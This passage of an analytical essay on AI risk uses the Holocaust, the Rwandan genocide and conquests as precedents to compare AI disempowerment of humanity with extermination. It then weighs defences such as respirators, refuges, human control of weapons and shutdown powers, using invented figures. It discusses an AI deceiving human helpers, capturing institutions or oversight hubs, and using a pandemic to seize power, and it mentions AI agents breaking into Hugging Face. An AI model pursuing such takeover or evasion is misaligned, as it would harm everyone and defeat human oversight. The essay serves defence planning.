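About 2,300 Dutch soldiers also died in the five days of fighting. Adding them triples the share to about 0.04%, which is still tiny. So the Observatory is right that a population can surrender while nearly all of its people are alive and unhurt.

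The invading army is a much more serious omission. Germany attacked with about 750,000 soldiers, or one for every 12 inhabitants, which is four times the usual rule of thumb for occupying forces. The Dutch surrendered because that army was already winning and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. At the same ratio, invading the whole world would take more than 680 million soldiers. The death toll shows how few people the Germans had to kill, but it doesn't measure how much force they needed to have available. An AI might replace some of that force with a threat, but the threat would have to be as believable as the army was.

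The surrender was also incomplete. The queen and the government had escaped to London, the navy and the colonies kept fighting, and Allied armies freed the country five years later.

Surrender did not keep people safe under the occupation, either. In July 1942, two years after the fighting stopped, the Germans began systematically deporting Jews from the Netherlands. Tammes (2022), in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, followed the records of about 117,000 of them and found that only about 28% survived the war.

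### Operation Reinhard

Most of the Jews whom the Nazis murdered lived further east. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. In the autumn of 1941 the SS, the Nazi organisation that controlled the police and the camps, began to prepare Operation Reinhard. This was a plan to murder the roughly two million Jews in the General Government, a large part of occupied Poland. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Reinhard (Einsatz Reinhard)*, the perpetrators had killed about 1.7 million people by November 1943, most of them in three killing centres.

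The Nazis killed fastest in the late summer and autumn of 1942. Lewi Stone describes his 2019 study of this period in The Conversation's *Quantifying the Holocaust*. Because the Nazis destroyed nearly all their records, Stone used the historian Yitzhak Arad's list of about 500 rail transports from some 400 Jewish communities. He found that after Hitler ordered the killing sped up in July, the perpetrators murdered about 1.5 million people in 100 days, or roughly 15,000 a day. Tammes explains that Stone's data also cover Auschwitz and mass shootings, so not all of these deaths were part of Operation Reinhard. The killing slowed when hardly any Jews remained alive in the area.

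Few men staffed the killing centres. According to Arad's *Operation Reinhard*, each had 20 to 30 SS men and 60 to 120 auxiliaries. Arad also cites a report by the operation's commander, Odilo Globocnik, that gives its total personnel as 434. The SS also trained about 5,082 auxiliaries, many of them captured Soviet soldiers, to guard camps, clear ghettos and escort trains, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Trawniki*.

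These 5,500 men had a lot of help, as did the 500 Spaniards who conquered Mexico. Regional police and civilian authorities helped to deport people from the ghettos. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Railways and the Holocaust* describes how the Transport Ministry arranged the trains and the Foreign Office negotiated with Germany's allies to hand over their Jews. In the camps, the SS forced Jewish prisoners to do much of the labour before killing them too. The German army had already conquered the country, and the occupiers had already confined the victims, whom they deceived about where the trains were going.

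Even then, prisoners revolted at Treblinka and Sobibor in 1943. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, feared more revolts and ordered the murder of the remaining Jewish labourers in the Lublin district. More than 2,000 men took part in the shootings, which killed about 42,000 people in two days.

### Rwanda

In April 1994, after the assassination of Rwanda's president, extremists in the government began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. It lasted about 100 days. Human Rights Watch's *Numbers* concludes that at least half a million people died, including about three quarters of the country's Tutsi. *How Many Died in Rwanda?* (Verpoorten, 2020) finds evidence that the census had undercounted the Tutsi, and estimates that the killers murdered between 562,000 and 662,000 of them.

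Stone puts the pace of the killing in Rwanda at 8,000 deaths a day, based on a total of 800,000, which is higher than Verpoorten's. Verpoorten's range implies about 5,600 to 6,600 a day. But Rwanda had far fewer Tutsi than occupied Europe had Jews. After adjusting for the size of the targeted group, Tammes found that the killing in Rwanda was about 1.8 times as fast as that of August to October 1942. In *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*, Geggel consulted the historian Christopher Browning, who said that Rwanda had the higher average rate but the Nazis reached the higher peak.

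The Rwandan campaign used many more killers. For *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) interviewed 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed, and asked how many people had joined their attacks and from how wide an area. He scaled their answers up to the whole country and estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in violence, or 14–17% of adult men in the Hutu majority. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* later used court records and found slightly more, with 229,000 to 234,000 people guilty of violent offences. Straus thinks a small minority, made up of soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians, probably did most of the killing.

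Those killers worked through a state that reached into every village. Straus counts 145 communes, divided into about 1,510 sectors and 6,300 cells. According to Verpoorten, local officials had recorded the ethnicity of every resident before the genocide. Human Rights Watch describes administrators giving orders to militias, and civilians with no legal authority getting soldiers to help with their attacks. *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* argues that the commitment of state institutions signaled to ordinary people that they should take part and led them to expect no punishment.

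Transport mattered too, even in a small country. In research summarised by the American Economic Association, the economist Rogall compared areas with different rainfall. Where heavy rain made the dirt roads hard to use, fewer militiamen arrived and fewer local civilians joined in the killing. The armed groups depended on that local help, and resistance from the villagers would probably have overwhelmed them.

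Straus found no genocide in the communes that the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front controlled, and the campaign ended when the rebels defeated the government in July. But there was also no genocide in one commune that the government controlled, Giti.

### Allies for the conqueror, control for the killers

The conquerors gained control gradually, by turning enemies into allies and using existing rulers and officials, whereas the organisers of both genocides had control before the killing began. German forces had occupied Poland for two and a half years when the first of Operation Reinhard's three killing centres opened in March 1942, and the Rwandan organisers were part of the government. Both genocides fit the order of events in AI 2027, where control comes first and killing later.

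These cases don't prove that an AI would have to follow the same order. In Poland and Rwanda, the killers' methods required them to gather their victims or find them one by one, which is very hard to do in territory that someone else governs. A weapon that spread by itself would not have that limitation.

The cases give stronger evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone. The Rwandan killers had soldiers, roadblocks, population records and help from neighbours who knew the victims by name, in a country smaller than Belgium. About a quarter of the Tutsi still survived, whereas an AI exterminating humanity could leave at most about one person in 1.64 million alive.

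The killing would also have to be much faster. At 15,000 deaths a day, killing today's population would take about 1,500 years, and more than 20 times as many babies would be born each day as people were killed. No one has ever killed by these methods at a rate that would stop the world's population from growing.

Conquest is easier to scale up than extermination because a conqueror can recruit former enemies. When Cortés won over a city, he had more warriors and fewer opponents. A regime that sets out to destroy a minority can recruit from the majority, as the Rwandan government did. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have no such majority, so it would have to deceive its human helpers about its aim, as the Spaniards perhaps deceived their allies about who would rule. The AI's deception would be harder to keep up as the killing spread.

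### If machines replaced the people

The strongest reason to distrust these precedents is that an AI might not need human helpers. In Rwanda there was about one perpetrator for every three victims, and at that ratio killing 8.2 billion people would take about 2.7 billion perpetrators. Operation Reinhard directly employed 5,500 men, not counting the railways, the police or the army, and at its ratio of men to victims the killing would take about 27 million people. Human Rights Watch warns that no simple formula links the number of killers to the number of victims, so these figures show only that the labour would be enormous.

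Today's humanoid robots are too few and too limited to carry out an extermination, but their number could grow quickly, and armed machines need not be humanoid. Such machines would not refuse orders, need an ideology or stop work when it rained. They would help a conqueror too, but it can already get most of the labour it needs from the people it conquers. Better robots would therefore help with extermination more than with disempowerment, and the historical gap in difficulty between the two may shrink.

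History also can't show what happens when nobody is left outside the conqueror's rule. The largest premodern empires mostly ruled about 60 million people, according to a reader of Kokotajlo's talk, and the Mongols reached about 110 million before their empire split within a generation. Slow communication and disputes between heirs helped limit the size of these empires, but an AI need not have either problem.

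Outsiders also decided how several of these cases ended. Foreign armies freed the Netherlands and Poland from the Nazis, and the rebels who ended the Rwandan genocide had formed their army in exile. If an AI seized or attacked the whole world, people could not expect a rescue from outside. The attackers in these cases had outside support too. Cortés and Pizarro got ships, horses and fresh soldiers from across an ocean, and the killers in Poland could rely on German industry, which the killing left intact. An AI at war with all of humanity would have only the supplies its own machines could make.

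## Choose defences against one outcome or both

People facing a worldwide attack would have to rely on defences they had already prepared, because nobody outside could rescue them. Some defences protect only people's lives, and others protect only their power. A government could have masks for all its citizens and still lose control of its army. Firm control of the army, meanwhile, would not stop a pandemic from killing most of the population.

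| Defence | What it mainly limits | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic detection | Mass death | Gives people time to protect themselves | Helps against only one kind of attack |
| Protective equipment | Mass death | Keeps essential workers healthy | People need it quickly and have to wear it properly |
| Refuges | Mass death, above all extinction | Keep alive a group that could recover | The survivors may have no power |
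| Smaller nuclear arsenals | Mass death | Leave fewer weapons for an AI to set off | May make nuclear states easier to disarm |
| Human control of weapons | Disempowerment | Lets people refuse to use force for the AI | People may approve whatever the AI suggests |
| Dispersed authority | Disempowerment | Makes the AI capture several institutions | Slows people's own response |
| Checks on AI in government | Disempowerment | Help people find and reverse an AI's influence | The people checking may depend on AI too |
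| Manual fallbacks | Both | Keep essential services going without AI | Skills fade, and spare capacity costs money |
| Independent communications | Both | Let people warn each other and verify orders | Hidden links to the main network may remain |
| Means to shut down computing | Both | Stop the AI itself | Probably fail once the AI has spread |

The categories overlap. In the Sable story, the AI uses a pandemic to gain power, so good masks would have saved lives and made its takeover harder.

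### Keeping people alive

In October 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who has run the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, set out a plan against engineered pandemics in *The Four Pillars*. The pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out, early detection and quickly developed medicines. Any pathogen has to enter a human body before it can hurt anyone, so masks and clean air should help even against one that nobody has imagined. This partly answers the argument that people can't prepare for weapons a cleverer opponent might invent.

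The plan favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable masks with replaceable filters. They typically let through less than 1% of particles, cost under $50 and can last six months without new filters. If everyone wears one, air passing from one person to another goes through two masks, so less than one particle in 10,000 gets through.

Between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to keep going out to run power stations, water treatment plants and hospitals while everyone else stayed at home. Snyder-Beattie thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, which is less than most buyers pay today, although some manufacturers say they can make them for under $5. The government bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024, or 9% of the target.

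Masks help only if people know when to put them on. The plan's goal is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have caught it. If infections doubled every three days, they would double ten times in a month, growing from 0.1% of people to nearly everyone. The pathogen would therefore have to be detected by the time about eight million people had caught it. A month's warning might not be enough, since the WHO took about that long to declare COVID-19 an emergency.

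Finland and Switzerland already have shelters for all their citizens that keep out biological and chemical threats. The shelters would cover only about 0.2% of humanity, or some 16 million people, but they could do much more to prevent extinction than to reduce the death toll. If 99.9% of those people died, 16,000 would still be alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. However, people could stay inside only while their food lasted, and an AI would easily know which countries to search for survivors.

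All this is still mostly a plan. According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks it could reduce the risk of human extinction from biological catastrophes by at least half, but the team is judging its own proposal. An AI that found people well protected against disease could use a different weapon, and one that had already captured the government could withhold the stockpiled masks.

Vermeer, who proposed RAND's study of extinction, recommends better pandemic surveillance too. In Scientific American he calls for fewer nuclear weapons and limits on the chemicals that trap the most heat. Since RAND thinks even today's arsenals would leave survivors, cutting them would probably do more to reduce deaths than to prevent extinction. Cuts might also weaken resistance to a takeover, because a smaller arsenal is easier to destroy. Limits on heat-trapping chemicals would do more to prevent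 extinction, because overheating the planet was the danger that came closest to disproving RAND's hypothesis.

### Keeping people in charge

An AI can't freely use an army whose soldiers and officers have to agree to each use of force. But the Federation of American Scientists' briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), warns that a human in the loop makes a difference only if that person can exercise real judgement. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a target an AI chose, on a map the AI drew, can exercise very little judgement.

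Forecasters of rapid change from AI and their critics both support keeping humans in control. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists their points of agreement, including that AI shouldn't control critical systems autonomously. But a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

When authority is dispersed, an AI must deceive or capture several institutions before it can do anything drastic. The 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because the plotters needed special forces who refused to obey. Sienicki and Sienicki's 2026 list of safeguards includes layered authorisation, which requires more than one approval for an important action. If an AI has an 80% chance of deceiving each of three offices that must approve an order, and the offices judge independently, it has about a 51% chance of deceiving all three. If the offices all consult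 the same AI adviser and make the same mistake, the chance is still 80%.

Checks on AI in government are meant to catch such dependence early. The Federation's briefing recommends independent evaluation of high-stakes systems, clear responsibility for what they do, and ways to intervene when they behave unexpectedly. It also recommends testing systems as people really use them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives an example of why this matters. A tool for predicting sepsis, which had no intent to deceive, appeared accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

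The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the US Capitol in September 2025. Speakers thought the government lacked the capacity to respond to more autonomous AI. Options from the meeting include contingency plans for losing control of AI and a single coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. A hub could help the government identify and respond to an attack faster, but a misaligned AI would have an obvious reason to seek a role in it.

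There is much less evidence for these defences than for masks. Researchers can measure how many particles a filter stops, but nobody has measured how much an extra signature or an outside audit reduces the chance of an AI takeover.

### Defences that help against both

Manual fallbacks are controls, equipment and staff that can keep a service going when its AI fails or people switch it off. They save lives by keeping water and electricity running, and they help people stay in control by weakening an AI's threat to stop working. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that as AI replaces workers in critical infrastructure, people will have fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want companies and governments to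 build in resilience now, before changes become too expensive. Competition discourages this, because a company saves money by dismissing engineers who can still run its plant by hand.

Independent communications let a ministry warn others or check an order by a route the AI doesn't control. They could also tell people about an epidemic in time for them to isolate. The Federation's briefing supports such networks in general terms by recommending redundancy and better crisis response. But a backup that shares software or power with the main network may fail with it, and an AI that can imitate a minister's voice could misuse a working line unless people have another way to prove who they are.

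Shutting down computing could stop an AI whether it was trying to disempower humanity or exterminate it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urges the US government to build the ability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. In June 2026 the government got two models withdrawn in about a day, but the company running them cooperated. No global option for stopping a rogue AI that has already spread looks reliable.

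Fallbacks also make a shutdown easier to order. Suppose a shutdown does 100 units of harm and an unstopped attack does 10,000 (both numbers are invented). If the shutdown would stop the attack, it is worth ordering when the chance of an attack is above 1%. If hospitals and power companies can manage without AI, so that a shutdown does only 10 units of harm, that threshold falls to 0.1%. Officials could then act on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, which matters most when they have little time to respond.

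Some money is available for such work. The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and the life sciences in the years ahead. The larger sum includes research on curing diseases, so we can't tell how much will go to defences against either outcome. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that the early OpenAI team thought AI's benefits depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

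### An example with two programmes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can afford only one of two programmes. It believes there is a 3% risk that an AI will take control, and that a third of such takeovers would end in extermination. It also believes there is a separate 1% risk that an AI will kill everyone in a direct strike, without taking control first. One programme keeps people in charge of weapons and government, and cuts the risk of takeover by 30%. The other provides masks, detection and refuges, and halves the risk that a direct strike kills everyone.

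| Outcome | Risk now | Points prevented by keeping people in charge | Points prevented by keeping people alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that leaves survivors | 2% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Takeover, then extermination | 1% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Direct strike | 1% | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **4%** | **0.9** | **0.5** |

An evaluator who cares only about extinction would choose masks and refuges, which prevent 0.5 points of extermination rather than 0.3. One who thinks disempowerment is just as bad would choose to keep people in charge, which prevents 0.9 points of disempowerment, including those 0.3 points of extermination. Most people are probably somewhere in between. Let w be how bad disempowerment with survivors is compared with extinction, where 0 means harmless and 1 means equally bad. Keeping people in charge is then the better choice if

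0.3 + 0.6w > 0.5

which is true when w is above one third.

The answer also depends on how often killing follows control. If a share q of takeovers ends in extermination, the condition becomes

0.9 × (q + (1 − q)w) > 0.5

| Share of takeovers that end in extermination | Keeping people in charge is better if w is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.41 |
| 33% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 56% or more | 0 |

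So if killing usually follows control, even someone who cares only about extinction should concentrate on preventing takeovers. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that about 25% of takeovers would end in extinction, including extinction that the AI didn't intend. But he thinks people should act much the same whether the figure is 10% or 90%, because either way humanity would be disempowered and would probably have a much worse future. This amounts to setting w close to 1, which makes preventing takeovers better whatever q is.

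Levin, who expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, would put q much higher, probably above 56%. This higher value points to the same programme for a different reason.

The example keeps the two programmes separate, but masks could also prevent some takeovers. Suppose one takeover in five depends on a pandemic, and the masks stop half of those. The survival programme then also lowers the chance of takeover by 0.3 percentage points, and a third of the takeovers it prevents would have ended in extermination. Keeping people in charge is now better only if w is above 0.75, up from one third.

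Cost can also change the choice. If keeping people in charge cost three times as much as masks and refuges, it would prevent 0.3 points for the same money that lets masks and refuges prevent 0.5. Even an evaluator who considered both outcomes equally bad might then start with masks and refuges. Snyder-Beattie thinks his first three pillars could provide widespread protection for under $1 billion. There is no comparable estimate for human control of weapons, where the main drawback may be slower armies rather than expense. The 30% is also the least reliable number in the example, for the same reason that nobody knows how much an outside audit would help.

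### How much precaution is enough?

Vermeer thinks people should choose defences that are also worthwhile for other reasons. Fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance would make humanity safer even if no AI attacked it, and AI safety research would reduce smaller harms more certain to occur. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people care a great deal about its likely benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

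The Existential Risk Observatory thinks this is far too little. It calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and irresponsible, because RAND's own report treats two of the three ways an AI might cause nuclear war as serious risks. It also argues that an AI could take control without killing many people. "Wait and see" is a little unfair to Vermeer, who wants governments to do several things now. But the Observatory has found a real gap, since everything on Vermeer's list apart from safety research mainly limits mass death. That focus is natural after a study of extinction, but it leaves people with little protection against a takeover that kills hardly anyone.

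In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for a broad range of defences, including alignment and societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that people can rely on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They also think the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

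Computer security is the best evidence for this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly a defence because defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. The transition was rough, and at one point teenagers could bring down major websites. But the danger in this case came from people misusing tools. Defenders could trust the tools, which weren't trying to seize anything themselves, but they may not be able to trust an AI that guards a power grid if it shares the attacker's aims.

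The most direct reply is that AI will soon overcome such limits. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that calculations about what it can't do no longer matter. Kapoor and colleagues say that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, and that expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. If the AI Futures Project is right, masks and manual controls would offer little protection against the most capable systems. These defences could still raise the minimum capability an AI would need to succeed, which is the level evaluators have to base their thresholds on, and give people longer to respond.

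Others want much more precaution. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the current path as having an "unacceptably high likelihood" of causing extinction. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority*, argues that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Taken literally, Krueger's argument sets w to zero, which in the example would favour masks and refuges unless most takeovers ended in extermination.

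Strict measures may also be hard to introduce. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The experts were not optimistic about most of them and became more sceptical about feasibility during the study. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions among the least promising, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. But they answered in early 2025, more than a year before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and might answer differently now.

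### When a defence creates a new danger

Emergency powers could let a government shut down a dangerous AI within hours, but they could also help someone seize power. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of interventions that act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal government through emergency declarations and executive orders. They accept that such steps can be justified, but think each feature raises the standard of proof. They also fear that emergency powers would become permanent and grow with every new technology.

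An office that could switch off any company's AI would reduce the number of institutions a usurper had to capture. Control of that office alone might let the usurper disable every rival system while leaving its own running. Suppose the office lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 3% to 2%, but adds a 0.5% risk that a misaligned AI or an ambitious official captures it. The total risk falls to 2.5%. If the added risk is 1.5%, the total rises to 3.5%, and the country would be safer without the office.

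Requiring a court or a second agency to agree would reduce the danger of capture, but it would take time that people might not have. One compromise is to let the office act alone for a few days and then require their approval to renew the order. This works better for measures that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a model, than for closing a national network. It also works only if the court can still meet and communicate after the shutdown.

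Using AI for defence involves a similar trade-off. The Federation wants governments to speed up defensive uses of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and infrastructure, where people alone may be too slow. But if every ministry installed the same AI defender, one flaw could disable it everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions on AI brittle because such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. A resilience programme that relied on a single model would be brittle for the same reason.
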